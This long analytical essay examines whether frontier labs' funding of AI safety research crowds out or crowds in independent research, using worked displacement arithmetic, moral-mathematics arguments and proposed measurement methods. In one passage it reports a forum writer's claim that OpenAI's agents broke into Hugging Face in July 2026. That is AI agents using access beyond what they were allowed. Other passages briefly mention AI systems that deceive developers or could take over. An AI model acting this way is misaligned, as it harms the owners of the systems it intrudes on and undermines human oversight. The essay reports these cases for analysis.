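When a lab publishes a model, software or a method, independents can start work that would otherwise have been too expensive. Gnewuch and Ruas mention PyTorch, a machine learning library that Meta created and researchers throughout the field now use. Meta's contribution is the difference between PyTorch and whatever researchers would have used instead. That difference could make a project possible for a small nonprofit that has no engineers to write its own software.

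Labs can also make a problem respectable. A university department may be reluctant to accept a thesis on whether AI systems will deceive their developers until a leading company publishes experiments on the question. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis while slipping in the topics the student considered important. Such students would find it easier to work openly if a lab took up their topic. But the department might then accept only the version of the problem that the lab studies.

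People who learn to do research at a lab sometimes go on to found independent organisations. Paul Christiano led a team working on the alignment of language models at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. OpenAI doesn't deserve all the credit, because Christiano had worked on alignment before he went there. Still, if a lab trains ten researchers and one later starts a nonprofit that employs thirty people, the gain to independent research could exceed what the lab displaced by hiring the ten.

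These gains usually take longer to appear than the losses, because a new researcher may spend years at a lab before founding anything.

The clearest evidence that one source of research money can attract another comes from defence. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research and development (R&D) led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. They used data on industries in many developed countries and on firms in France. Governments may choose to support industries that are already growing, so the researchers used changes in predicted defence spending to isolate the effect of the money.

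Their result compares percentages, while d compares amounts, so the result has to be converted before it can be used in the net-effect identity. Suppose a government spends $100 million on R&D in an industry where firms spend $200 million. An extra $10 million from the government would lead firms to spend $10 million to $12 million more, so d would be between −1 and −1.2. If the firms had been spending only $50 million, the same increase would lead them to spend $2.5 million to $3 million more, and d would be between −0.25 and −0.3.

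The study also measured how firms responded to public spending, whereas the question for AI safety is how independent funders respond to labs. A defence contractor may invest more because it expects to sell the result, but a foundation has no such reason to follow a lab into a topic. The study shows that crowding in can be large, so estimates of d for lab funding should allow for negative values, though it doesn't show that they are likely.

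### How far public money can replace lab money

If lab funding narrows research, governments could pay for the topics that labs neglect. Cuts in public money provide evidence on whether one kind of funding can replace another. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues linked the grants of researchers at 22 American universities to their patents, publications and careers. They studied large, temporary cuts in federal funding for a researcher's narrow field, which are useful here because the researchers had not caused them.

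After the cuts, researchers published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more. The papers they no longer published tended to be of higher quality. *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, was about the shift in American universities from federal to industry funding. We would expect patents to rise if some researchers turned to companies that wanted to own the results. On this reading, private money kept research going but changed what it produced.

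Because the cuts took public money away, they don't show what happens when it replaces corporate money. Public money can pay for salaries, computing power and research with no commercial value. It can't buy access to a lab's unreleased models or internal records unless the lab agrees, and it can't put a new safety method into a product. A government would need to pass a law to require labs to give outsiders access.

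Public funding is therefore a better substitute in some subjects than in others. It could fully support research on regulation, alignment theory or models that anyone can download. It could also pay people to test an unreleased model, but the tests would still depend on the lab. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities should stop trying to compete with corporate labs at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research. That would suit a public funder who wanted to pay for second opinions like Priya's.

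Myers's results suggest that a funder may have to pay a great deal to attract established researchers from distant subjects, and that they may return to their old subjects within five years. The funder would probably do better to support people who already work close to the neglected topic, and students who have not yet chosen one. Selective funding can work for a public body as well as for a company. In the example of the testers and critics, a public funder that gave 40 per cent of the critics the same kind of grants would keep the two groups equal.

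### A lab releases an interpretability tool

Suppose six people at a lab spend a year building a tool that traces a model's answer back to the internal features that produced it. The lab publishes the tool with its code. Two independent groups of three had been building their own tools, but both give up, and their members take ordinary software jobs. Five new groups of three start using the lab's tool, and all 15 people are new to safety research.

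Independent research has lost six people and gained 15, and the lab has added six units of work, so

d = (6 − 15) / 6 = −1.5

In the earlier field of 60 lab researchers and 40 independents, the release raises the total headcount to 115, of whom 66 work at labs. The lab share falls from 60 per cent to 57.4 per cent, so there is no share harm to subtract. With a unit of independent work again worth 1.5 units of lab work, the net effect is 1 + 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.25 per lab unit.

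This result depends on where the 15 people came from. Some of the groups that start using the tool may already have been doing other independent safety research. If so, they changed topic without adding anyone to the field.

| Groups whose members are new to safety research | Change in independent researchers | d |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | +9 | −1.5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| None | −6 | 1 |

Five groups use the tool in each row, so a count of users would be the same in every row. Only by looking at the groups' earlier work can we tell whether the tool has brought people into safety research or moved them from one part of it to another.

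Even if all 15 people are new, independents now depend more on the lab. Before the release, they had two tools developed without the lab's help. Now every group relies on the lab's tool, and the lab decides which models it supports and whether to keep it up to date. If the tool overlooks a form of deception in 20 per cent of cases, all five groups will overlook it in the same cases. With three tools that had the same failure rate but unrelated faults, all three would have missed it in less than 1 per cent of cases.

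The five groups can still do useful work. They may find problems in the lab's models that its staff missed. Since the code is public, they can also fix faults in the tool or keep a copy if the lab withdraws it. Coding agents have also made it cheaper to build a replacement.

Suppose, then, that work with the lab's tool is worth 1 per unit instead of 1.5. The lab's work is worth 6, the new groups' work is worth 15, and the loss of the two old groups subtracts 9, so the release is still worth 12. Losing the last independent tools would also mean that nobody could check the lab's tool against another, but the release would do net harm only if this caused more than 12 units of further damage. If the damage were 20 units, as in the earlier example of a field that lost its last independent evaluator, the release would leave the field 8 units worse off, even though the number of independent researchers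 had risen by nine.

A foundation could avoid most of that damage by paying three researchers' salaries to keep one of the old groups going. The five new groups could then check their most important results with a second tool.

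## One person's choice, everyone's choice, and the adjustments that follow

If Maya turns down a lab's offer, the lab hires its next choice, but if a hundred researchers turn down offers together, the labs may run out of replacements. An estimate that is right for one researcher can therefore be badly wrong for a whole community, because the baseline depends on how many decisions change at once.

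Suppose labs have 100 safety posts to fill and 150 people could do the work. If one person refuses, the labs can still fill every post, and the same is true for up to 50 refusals. But if 100 people refuse, only 50 candidates remain, and half the posts stay empty unless the labs raise pay or accept weaker applicants.

Empty lab posts help the field only if the people who refused them do something better. Suppose 50 people refuse lab posts, funders can create independent posts for 20 of them, and the other 30 leave for ordinary software jobs. With the illustrative values used earlier, the field loses 50 units of lab work worth 1 each, gains 20 units of independent work worth 1.5 each, and avoids share harm of 0.2 on each empty post. The net result is a loss of 10 (−50 + 30 + 10). With 40 new independent posts, it would be a gain of 20.

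A researcher rarely knows how many others will refuse. If there is a 10 per cent chance that at least 50 others will, her refusal has a 10 per cent chance of leaving a post empty. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) warned against ignoring small chances like this when the stakes are high. He put a voter's chance of deciding a US presidential election at about one in 100 million, even in a large marginal state, and argued that voting could still be worthwhile because the result affects the whole country.

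An organisation that advises many people has a different baseline from any one of its readers. Suppose 60 of the 150 candidates would apply only because a careers website lists the posts. If the site removes the listings, 90 candidates remain and ten posts stay empty. The site's decision therefore changes the number of posts the labs fill by ten, even though no single application from the 60 would change it at all. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* similarly argues that, for people who try to enter the field from other careers, the success rate that does the most good overall often differs from the one that suits the individuals.

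### Ellen and 80,000 Hours

This difference matters in a dispute between Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, and 80,000 Hours, which lists lab jobs on its website. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen gave four reasons for staying away:

- Labs make their models more complex and connect them to more of the world faster than anyone can find general ways to contain them.
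- Safety research helps labs sell more capable systems, and studying dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas.
- Competition changes the job. Managers can move safety researchers onto other work, and long hours among similarly paid colleagues can distort their judgement.
- A safety team makes a lab look responsible.

Someone asked Ellen why it would be worse for a member of the effective altruism community to take a lab job than for an outsider. Ellen replied that seeing this as an individual decision was too limiting, since a protest also works better when more people turn up. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, a whole community would see that it might need to restrict the labs. He would rather less talented people took the jobs.

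80,000 Hours disagreed. A staff member replied that it listed lab jobs, including ones outside safety, mainly because they could be the best career step for some readers. Ellen quoted the organisation's article on the subject, which urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining a company that might do great harm and said the right choice depended on the person and the role. The article also argued that a leading but careful lab could do a lot of good, and that labs were good places to gain skills and contacts.

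Ellen's first three reasons imply that lab safety work is worth little or does harm. They would be just as strong if only one person in the world could do the work, so they have little to do with replaceability. In the net-effect identity, they lower vL, the value of a unit of lab work. Lowering vL from 1 to −0.3 changes the effect of 100 people refusing from a loss of 10 units for the field to a gain of 55.

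Replaceability affects only how much one person adds, by taking a job, to the harm Ellen fears or the benefit 80,000 Hours hopes for. It doesn't affect 80,000 Hours' claims about careful labs and career skills either.

The argument about reputation depends heavily on replaceability. One commenter told Ellen that if a concerned researcher refused the post, someone less skilled and less worried about safety would take it, and the lab would look almost as responsible as before. The commenter added that people in an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so colleagues who keep hearing a persuasive warning will take it more seriously. Both points could be true, because colleagues who see a safety team every day can tell whether it is good or mediocre, while investors and politicians may not be able to.

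If so, one refusal hardly affects a lab's reputation, but refusals by most of the field might. Another reader asked whether 80,000 Hours' recommendations made the labs look better. Any such effect comes from the organisation's decision to list the jobs, so a reader deciding whether to apply can mostly ignore it. 80,000 Hours may therefore be right that some of its readers should apply, even if Ellen is right that it should not be recruiting for the labs. But numbers alone are not enough for Ellen's case, because he also has to show that the work the labs would lose is worth less than what the community would do instead.

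### Three labs and one professor

Suppose a professor does independent safety research at a university, and labs A, B and C all want to hire her. A hires her, and the university closes her post. If A had not hired her, B or C would have, so A's marginal harm is zero. The same would be true of B or C if either had hired her instead. Yet if none of the three had wanted her, the field would still have an independent post worth 1.5 units. Philosophers call such a loss overdetermined, because it would have happened even if any one of the labs had acted differently.

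Zero is the right figure for A's own decision if another lab is certain to hire her. But all three labs can use the same excuse, and the field then loses the post without anyone counting the loss. In practice, it isn't certain that another lab would hire her. If B and C would each have done so with a probability of 80 per cent, and their decisions are independent, there is a 4 per cent chance that neither would (0.2 × 0.2), so A's expected harm is 0.06 units. It would be higher if the same event, such as a fall in technology shares, could stop both B and C from hiring.

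Another answer is to assess the labs as a group. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit described two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. Parfit concluded that looking only at the effects of single acts is a mistake, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here, that group includes all three labs but not a bank that never wanted the professor.

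A government can use group assessment to see that a rule covering all three labs could save the post. The assessment is less helpful to A, which controls only its own offers. The group may also be hard to identify. In the earlier example of 150 candidates for 100 posts, a post stays empty only if at least 51 candidates refuse, and any 51 could form the group.

Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that individuals make decisions and groups don't, so each person should do whatever has the best expected effect. He compared the gunmen's position to a flat valley, where neither can reach higher ground alone. If trying has no downside and there is any chance that the others will try too, each should try.

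But A would lose something by holding back, because B or C would get the professor's work. Parfit noted that even a small loss turns the flat valley into a coordination problem, in which each side needs to know what the others will do. A pact not to hire her would limit her freedom and might break competition law, but the labs could agree to pay for a successor at the university.

The same reasoning applies to researchers who agree with Ellen. In the 1984 book, Parfit said that someone who could persuade a group to do better ought to do so, even if her own act was already the best available to her alone. A researcher therefore has a stronger reason to refuse a lab post if 50 others would follow her than if nobody would.

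The remaining answer divides the harm among the labs. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that counterfactuals give odd results when several people contribute to an outcome, and proposed the Shapley value instead. This is the average loss a lab adds across every order in which the labs could enter the market one at a time. With three labs, there are six orders. The first lab to enter takes the professor and causes the whole loss, and the other two add nothing. Each lab comes first in two of the six orders, so each is responsible for a third of the loss, or 0.5 units. The shares add up to the 1.5 units that the field lost.

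Marginal harms don't have to add up in this way. They add up to zero for the three labs, and in other cases they add up to more than the total. If only A wants the professor and the university could easily have replaced her, A's offer and the university's decision to close the post are both necessary for the loss, so each has a marginal harm of 1.5. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) gives a similar example with a benefit: if two people can save two lives only by acting together, each should think of herself as saving two. This counts lives twice only if someone adds the two figures together.

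Choosing by Shapley value can lead to the wrong act. Suppose A has one post and can hire either the professor or a junior researcher from a nonprofit. The junior researcher's departure would cost independent research 0.4 units, and no other lab wants to hire them. By Shapley value, hiring the professor does 0.5 units of harm, which is more than 0.4, so A should hire the junior researcher. But B then hires the professor anyway, and independent research loses 1.9 units instead of the 1.5 it would have lost if A had hired the professor.

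Parfit had made the same objection to dividing benefits into shares. Suppose four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, and you could either join them as a fifth or save ten other people on your own. If you join, your equal share, which is also your Shapley value, is 20 lives. That seems better than ten, but the four would have rescued all the miners without you, so joining them only means that the ten other people die.

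The shares also change with the list of participants. If we include the professor, who could have turned down every offer, her share of the harm is three-quarters and each lab's falls from a third to a twelfth, even though the labs' behaviour is the same. I would use Shapley values to divide a bill, such as the successor's salary, and group assessment to decide whether a rule for all three labs is worth having. The expected marginal effect is the better guide when one lab or one researcher is deciding what to do.

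### What the labs would buy anyway

The reasoning so far assumes that the labs' demand for safety research is fixed. In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argued that this demand adjusts. A lab has commercial reasons to pay for safety, since accidents can lead to lawsuits, regulation and a bad reputation. It therefore spends on safety until another dollar there would bring in no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If outsiders do work that the lab would have paid for, the lab can do less of it.

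For example, suppose the first unit of safety work is worth 99 to the lab, the second 98, and so on, while the same money spent on capabilities would always bring in 50. If L is the amount of safety work the lab pays for and O is the amount it gets from outsiders, it stops when

100 − (L + O) = 50

so L = 50 − O. Without outside help, the lab buys 50 units. If outsiders supply 10, it buys 40 and the total is still 50. If outside work is only half as useful to the lab as its own, those 10 units reduce its spending by only five. Research on problems that the lab has no commercial reason to solve doesn't reduce it at all.

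The forum writer thought the same effect applied to hiring, so a strong researcher who joins a lab to do commercially useful safety work adds little. If an equally good replacement would have cost more, hiring her also saves the lab money, which it will probably spend on capabilities. The writer thought this extra harm was small because labs' safety budgets are small.

A second adjustment happens through public concern. When AI systems visibly go wrong, companies and governments worry more and do more about safety. Visible failures then become less common, concern fades and effort falls. The writer compared this to a thermostat. On this view, research that prevents minor accidents may remove the warnings that would have led to stricter rules, so even work that the lab would not have paid for can lose much of its effect over time.

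The writer claimed that both adjustments became much more important after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the writer, OpenAI's safety effort had not kept up with its models' growing capabilities, and the incident gave AI companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. In the example above, if the incident makes each unit of safety work worth 20 more to the lab, the lab buys 70 units instead of 50. That is a larger change than outsiders could make by supplying 10 units themselves. The claim is plausible, but the writer gave no figures for how much companies' spending had changed.

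The writer also set several limits on the argument. It does not imply that lab safety work is useless, because people who care about catastrophic risks may notice when a lab is hiding a problem instead of fixing it. Some labs may spend money on such risks for reasons other than profit. The argument applies much less to ambitious alignment research or to ways of verifying a treaty. Responses to warnings can be late, too weak or too strong. And once AI systems can take over, the next failure may leave nobody able to respond.

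An accident that serves as a warning also has victims, and nobody can be sure that the next one will be bad enough to change policy but mild enough to survive. Research that exposes an AI system's dangerous tendency during testing can raise concern without anyone getting hurt.

Labs can also respond to safety work by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* compares this to drivers who go faster when cars become safer, and illustrates it with a model of a single lab. If C is the capability of the system the lab releases and S is the amount of safety work, the probability of avoiding catastrophe can be written as e^(−C/S). The lab chooses C to maximise

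e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better the lab thinks life without the new system would be than a catastrophe. As long as S is larger than k, its best choice is C = S − k. With k at 1, increasing S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 per cent. The extra safety work has made catastrophe more likely.

That result depends on the lab always gaining from more capability. In aviation, where an airline would gain very little by flying more recklessly, safety improvements have made each flight much safer. A commenter also doubted that danger was holding labs back much when the post appeared, in which case safety work could not make them less cautious. The author agreed, but thought this could change once more capable systems offered much larger gains and risks.

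### When encouragement changes little

Suppose a foundation or a careers website encourages safety researchers to work at labs. If the labs would have bought the same work anyway, the encouragement adds little harm and little benefit. Its effect per unit of encouraged work is the net effect per unit multiplied by the proportion that is additional, meaning work the labs would not otherwise have bought. If that proportion is a tenth, the net effect of −0.25 in the earlier example with a displacement fraction of 0.7 becomes −0.025, and a net effect of +0.5 becomes +0.05. So critics and defenders of the labs can both overestimate the importance of an organisation that promotes lab jobs.

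This holds only if the encouragement doesn't lead labs to hire nonprofit researchers like Maya in place of software engineers. The argument also fails when the lab is short of people, not money. Suppose a lab has the budget for 20 research leads but can find only 12 who are good enough. If one more is persuaded to join, the lab gains all of that person's work, because the position would otherwise have stayed empty. Nonprofits also find these people the hardest to replace, so encouragement is most likely to reduce independent research in the same cases where it is most likely to increase lab research.

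Encouragement can also change what work a lab wants to fund. If customers or future employees reward a lab for its work on catastrophic risks, the lab has a reason to do more of it, and the additional proportion will be higher. Praising any lab with a large safety team may only give it a reason to hire more people whose work looks good.

### How far to follow the adjustments

Every adjustment can cause another, so an estimate has to stop somewhere. A reasonable rule is to follow each adjustment as long as you can say who would make it and why, and to stop when the remaining ones together could not change the decision. Adjustments that would come too late to matter can be left out.

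Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund one safety post inside a lab. The table shows the effects in order, using the earlier illustrative values.

| What happens | Effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The lab gains a safety researcher | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| She leaves an independent nonprofit | −1.50 | −0.50 |
| The nonprofit has an 80% chance of replacing her with a newcomer whose work is worth 1.2 | +0.96 | +0.46 |
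| Labs hold a larger share of the field | −0.20 | +0.26 |
| There is a 50% chance that the lab drops a similar post it would have paid for itself | −0.40 | −0.14 |

Dropping the other post loses one unit of lab work but avoids 0.2 of share harm, a net loss of 0.8. The last effect is half of that, assuming that the person who would have filled the post stays in an ordinary software job.

If the foundation thinks that all later adjustments together could add or subtract at most 0.1, it can stop at −0.14 and reject the post. If they could add 0.3, for example because people trained at the lab might later found nonprofits, it has to continue. It should also compare the result with its other options. If its next-best grant is worth 2, it can reject the lab post at once, because no total in the table is close to 2.

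Stopping the estimate early can make a net harm look like a net benefit, or the reverse. A critic who stopped at the second row would reject the post, and a defender who stopped at the third would approve it, even if both did the arithmetic correctly. Stopping early also favours effects that are quick and easy to count. The foundation will see within weeks whether the researcher has left her nonprofit, but may need a year to learn that the lab has dropped another post.

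## How displacement can be measured, and why estimates stay wide

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of d, the displacement fraction, for lab-funded safety research. The closest evidence comes from programmes that train new researchers, and most of it leaves out what those researchers would otherwise have done. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked the published results of 17 programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay traced more than 600 past participants in nine fellowships. His preliminary results suggest that about 80 per cent still work in AI safety, but they don't show how many would have done so without a fellowship.

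Unpublished estimates may exist. The director of MATS wrote in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's post that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme's impact in detail several times and never shared the results publicly.

### Asking people what they would have done

The cheapest method is to ask researchers what they would be doing without the lab's money, as MATS asked its scholars. Accurate answers would show how much independent work each person gave up, but not whether somebody else took it over, since a researcher who leaves a nonprofit may never hear what it did with her salary.

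Economists have checked answers of this kind against randomised trials, where chance decides who gets help and the people who miss out show what would have happened to the rest without it. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants in a business plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average, and asked how likely they would be to run a firm if their result had been reversed. The losers judged fairly accurately how much winning would have raised that chance, but the winners exaggerated how much the prize had helped them. Jakiela and her co-authors found better judgement in Nairobi, where young women in a trial of cash grants and small franchises had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about the effects on their choice of occupation.

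A lab fellow is in the same position as the competition's winners. If she exaggerates what the fellowship did for her, she will understate the independent work she would have done without it, and the estimate of d will be too low. Gratitude or the hope of a permanent job would bias her answer in the same direction. Other people have reasons to give answers that make the estimate too high. A candidate negotiating her pay may exaggerate her other offers, and a nonprofit director appealing for money may say that the labs are taking all the good staff.

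Better wording can reduce some of the bias. Graham and Coppock (2021) studied surveys that ask people how much a piece of information has changed their opinion. People exaggerated the change much less if they first stated their present opinion. Graham and Coppock also tested a format that asks for the present opinion and then for the opinion the person would have held without the information. A survey of fellows could likewise ask what they do now, and then what they would be doing if the lab had turned them down.

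Careful wording of survey questions can't correct for who replies. MATS heard from 123 former participants in a 2025 survey, and warned that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023, and 60 per cent named a programme or organisation it funded among the four main influences on their careers. But it had found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of work, and those who knew who was asking may have thought of its grantees first. Naming an influence also doesn't show what would have happened without it, since someone who credits a university group might have entered the field a year later anyway.

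### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Many programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. Applicants just above the cut-off should closely resemble those just below it, so if their careers later diverge, the offer is probably the reason. Jacob and Lefgren studied health research grants this way, and Thomas-Walters proposes the same method for safety fellowships. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers twice. The changes between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who did best had started with a below-average rating. When scores are this noisy, a half-point gap at the cut-off is weak evidence that one applicant is better than another.

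Suppose someone follows 100 people on each side of a lab fellowship's cut-off and counts what they are doing 18 months later.

| Work after 18 months | Just accepted | Just rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-funded safety work | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| Independent safety work | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| Anything else | 20 | 55 | −35 |

The offers added 50 units of lab-funded work and seem to have reduced independent work by 15 units, so d is 15/50, or 0.3. Because of chance variation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss is wide, from about 3 people to 27, so d could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.54 even if the gain of 50 is exact. With 400 people on each side, the interval for d would narrow to about 0.18 to 0.42. Thomas-Walters notes that LASR Labs, a training programme, takes only 12 to 16 people at a time, so a useful study would have to combine several programmes.

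Some pools of applicants are much larger. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small groups working on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 37.4 per cent, which implies roughly 870 applications. Researchers could follow the applicants the fund rejected to see how many joined labs after failing to get independent money.

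Programmes don't always select applicants by a single cutoff. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 applicants who failed a scored stage, eight of whom mentors still ranked as candidates. An analyst can allow for such exceptions: if crossing the cutoff raises the chance of an offer by only 50 percentage points, the effect of an offer is twice the difference in outcomes between applicants on either side of it. Poor records are harder to fix. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that many organisations treat all rejected applicants alike, however close they came to a place.

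The result also applies only to applicants near the cut-off. One person who helps select participants for ML4Good, another training programme, objected that the best three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that those three are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field unaided. In a lab fellowship, the strongest fellows therefore probably have the best independent alternatives, so the average d for the whole programme may be higher than d at the cut-off. A lab deciding whether to add ten places needs the figure at the cut-off, while a government judging the whole programme needs the average.

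### How one offer changes other people's careers

Comparing accepted and rejected applicants works only if the offers don't affect the rejected applicants, which is unlikely when people compete for the same jobs.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested job-search help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, then randomly chose who would get it. This let them compare job seekers who got no help in markets where many others did with those in markets where nobody got help. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains didn't last and came partly at the expense of eligible people who had not received help, so the programme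 seemed to have very little net benefit.

The same thing could happen in the fellowship example. Suppose that, without the fellowship, 30 people in each group of 100 would have done independent work. The fellowship draws ten of them out of the accepted group. Nonprofits fill five of the vacancies with rejected applicants and close the other five posts. The counts are then 20 and 35, as in the table, and the comparison shows a loss of 15. But independent research has lost only five posts, so the true d is 5/50, or 0.1.

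Comparing accepted and rejected applicants can also underestimate displacement. If labs bid up pay and nonprofits create fewer posts as a result, both groups lose chances to do independent work, and none of that loss shows up in the difference between them.

The French trial could detect such effects because it had 235 separate markets. Safety researchers work in something close to a single international market, so there is no untouched market to compare it with. A lab could randomly vary the number of fellowships it offers in different topics, but there are few topics, and researchers can move between them.

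### Before and after a shock

Sudden events can show how the whole field adjusts. The FTX Future Fund, a large source of money for AI safety, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A researcher could compare the groups or topics affected by such an event with similar ones that weren't, both before and after it happened.

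The loss of FTX money reduced independent funding, so it could be used to test whether labs or other funders supported the researchers who lost their grants. The closing of a lab team comes closer to measuring d, though in reverse. If a lab cuts 20 units of safety work and independent research gains four as a result, d is 0.2. But people who leave a lab in protest are more likely than the average lab researcher to choose independent work. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, instead moved to another lab, Anthropic.

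Other events at the same time can distort the comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the month that FTX collapsed, and interest in AI safety soared. An analyst who saw independent research grow in 2023 could wrongly conclude that the lost money hadn't mattered.

Labs also choose which topics to enter. Suppose independent papers rise from 50 to 55 on a topic that a lab enters and from 50 to 60 on a similar topic that no lab enters. The comparison suggests that the lab displaced five papers. But if the lab chose its topic because it was about to grow quickly, and independent researchers would otherwise have published 70 papers on it, the lab actually displaced 15.

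Some of the data for comparing topics already exist. Gnewuch and Ruas collected papers along with their year, field, funders and authors' affiliations. The affiliations would help identify papers by lab employees that list no funder. Someone would still need to pick out the safety papers, add those published since 2022 and decide which authors count as independent.

With so few large funders, even a long list of grants contains little independent information. If Coefficient Giving changes its strategy, a hundred of its grants may change together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of grants per funder and ρ is the correlation between grants from the same funder. With 100 grants from each of three funders and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so the 300 grants provide about as much information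 as ten independent ones.

The size of the event matters too. Suppose a lab filled its first 50 safety posts mostly with software engineers and displaced five independent researchers, then filled the next 50 partly from nonprofits and displaced 25. The average d is 0.3 across all 100 posts but 0.5 across the last 50. Closing the whole team might reveal something like the overall average, which would be a poor guide to the effect of adding a 101st post.

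### Forecasts by funders and hiring managers

The people who control grants and jobs can also forecast what they or others would do otherwise. This method suits rare decisions, such as large grants, because there will never be enough cases to compare. Its accuracy depends on whether anyone checks the forecasts afterwards.

GiveWell has more practice at estimating displacement than most funders, but its ranges are still wide. According to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024), it reduced the estimated value of a malaria programme in Burkina Faso by about 43 per cent because other funders might have paid for it. The 25th and 75th percentiles of its estimate were reductions of 23 and 64 per cent, so GiveWell thought the true figure was as likely to be outside that range as inside it. GiveWell paid the Center for Global Development, a research institute, $197,000 to ask officials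 and other funders why they had not supported such programmes, and worried that some would not answer frankly.

Checking estimates against results has revealed large errors. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes reviews in which GiveWell staff compare a grant's results with the original expectations, typically two to three years later. GiveWell found that the chlorine dispensers it had supported with a $65 million grant had about a third as many users as it had estimated. It has trouble forecasting donations too. Coefficient Giving reported that GiveWell's median projection in April 2023 was that it would raise $421 million from other sources in 2024, but it raised $307 million. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell said that, as far as its staff knew, systematic reviews of past grants were extremely rare among grantmakers.

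Hiring managers know who else was in the running for a job, while researchers and funders do not. In the discussion under her post, Thomas-Walters suggested asking managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this person had not applied. She found only one organisation that came close to this, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where an employer hired someone on its recommendation whom the employer had not otherwise been considering. A manager may still misjudge the runner-up, especially if admitting that the runner-up was nearly as good would make a costly search look unnecessary. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, collected everything she could find about hiring in the field and concluded that the published evidence had many gaps and was often outdated or unreliable.

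### What assumed ranges imply

Suppose that vL (the value of a unit of lab work) is 1, d is between −0.2 and 0.8, vI (the value of a unit of independent work) is between 0.5 and 2, and h (the share harm) is between 0 and 0.5. No data support these ranges, but they are wide enough to include many of the positions that informed people take.

The net effect per added lab unit is vL − d × vI − h. At best it is 1 + 0.2 × 2 − 0, or +1.4, and at worst it is 1 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.5, or −1.1. Both cases use the highest value for independent work, because a higher value makes crowding in more helpful and crowding out more harmful.

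With all three quantities at the midpoints of their ranges, the net effect is 1 − 0.3 × 1.25 − 0.25, or +0.375. The table varies one quantity at a time and keeps the other two at their midpoints.

| Quantity varied | Range | Net effect | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | −0.2 to 0.8 | +1.0 to −0.25 | 1.25 |
| h | 0 to 0.5 | +0.625 to +0.125 | 0.5 |
| vI | 0.5 to 2 | +0.6 to +0.15 | 0.45 |

Displacement (d) contributes most to the uncertainty and is the only parameter that can change the sign of the net effect on its own. The effect of vI grows with displacement, so vI can matter more than it does in the table. If d were 0.8, varying vI would move the net effect by 1.2 instead of 0.45. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three parameters are independent, the net effect is negative in about 20 per cent of cases, although this percentage is no more reliable than the ranges used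 to calculate it.

Even if a perfect study showed that d is exactly 0.3, the net effect could still be anything from −0.1 to +0.85. If d were below 0.25, the net effect would be positive throughout the assumed ranges. But no value of d up to 0.8 would make it negative throughout those ranges, because with vI at 0.5 and h at zero, the net effect is still +0.6 when d is 0.8.

People who disagree about vL would have even less reason to change their minds. If lab safety work mainly speeds up dangerous products, as Ellen argues, and vL is −0.3, the midpoint falls to −0.925 and the best case to +0.1. A study of careers can't test that claim or measure h. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies gain an appearance of legitimacy by supporting academics, and this could happen even if all of those academics would have done the same research without the money.

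### Missing numbers and worst cases

An evaluation in effect sets d to zero if it counts the papers a fellowship produced but ignores the independent papers its fellows would otherwise have written. At the midpoint values, leaving out both displacement and share harm raises the net effect from +0.375 to +1. If GiveWell had left funging out of its estimate for Burkina Faso because its figure was only a guess, the programme would have looked about 75 per cent more valuable.

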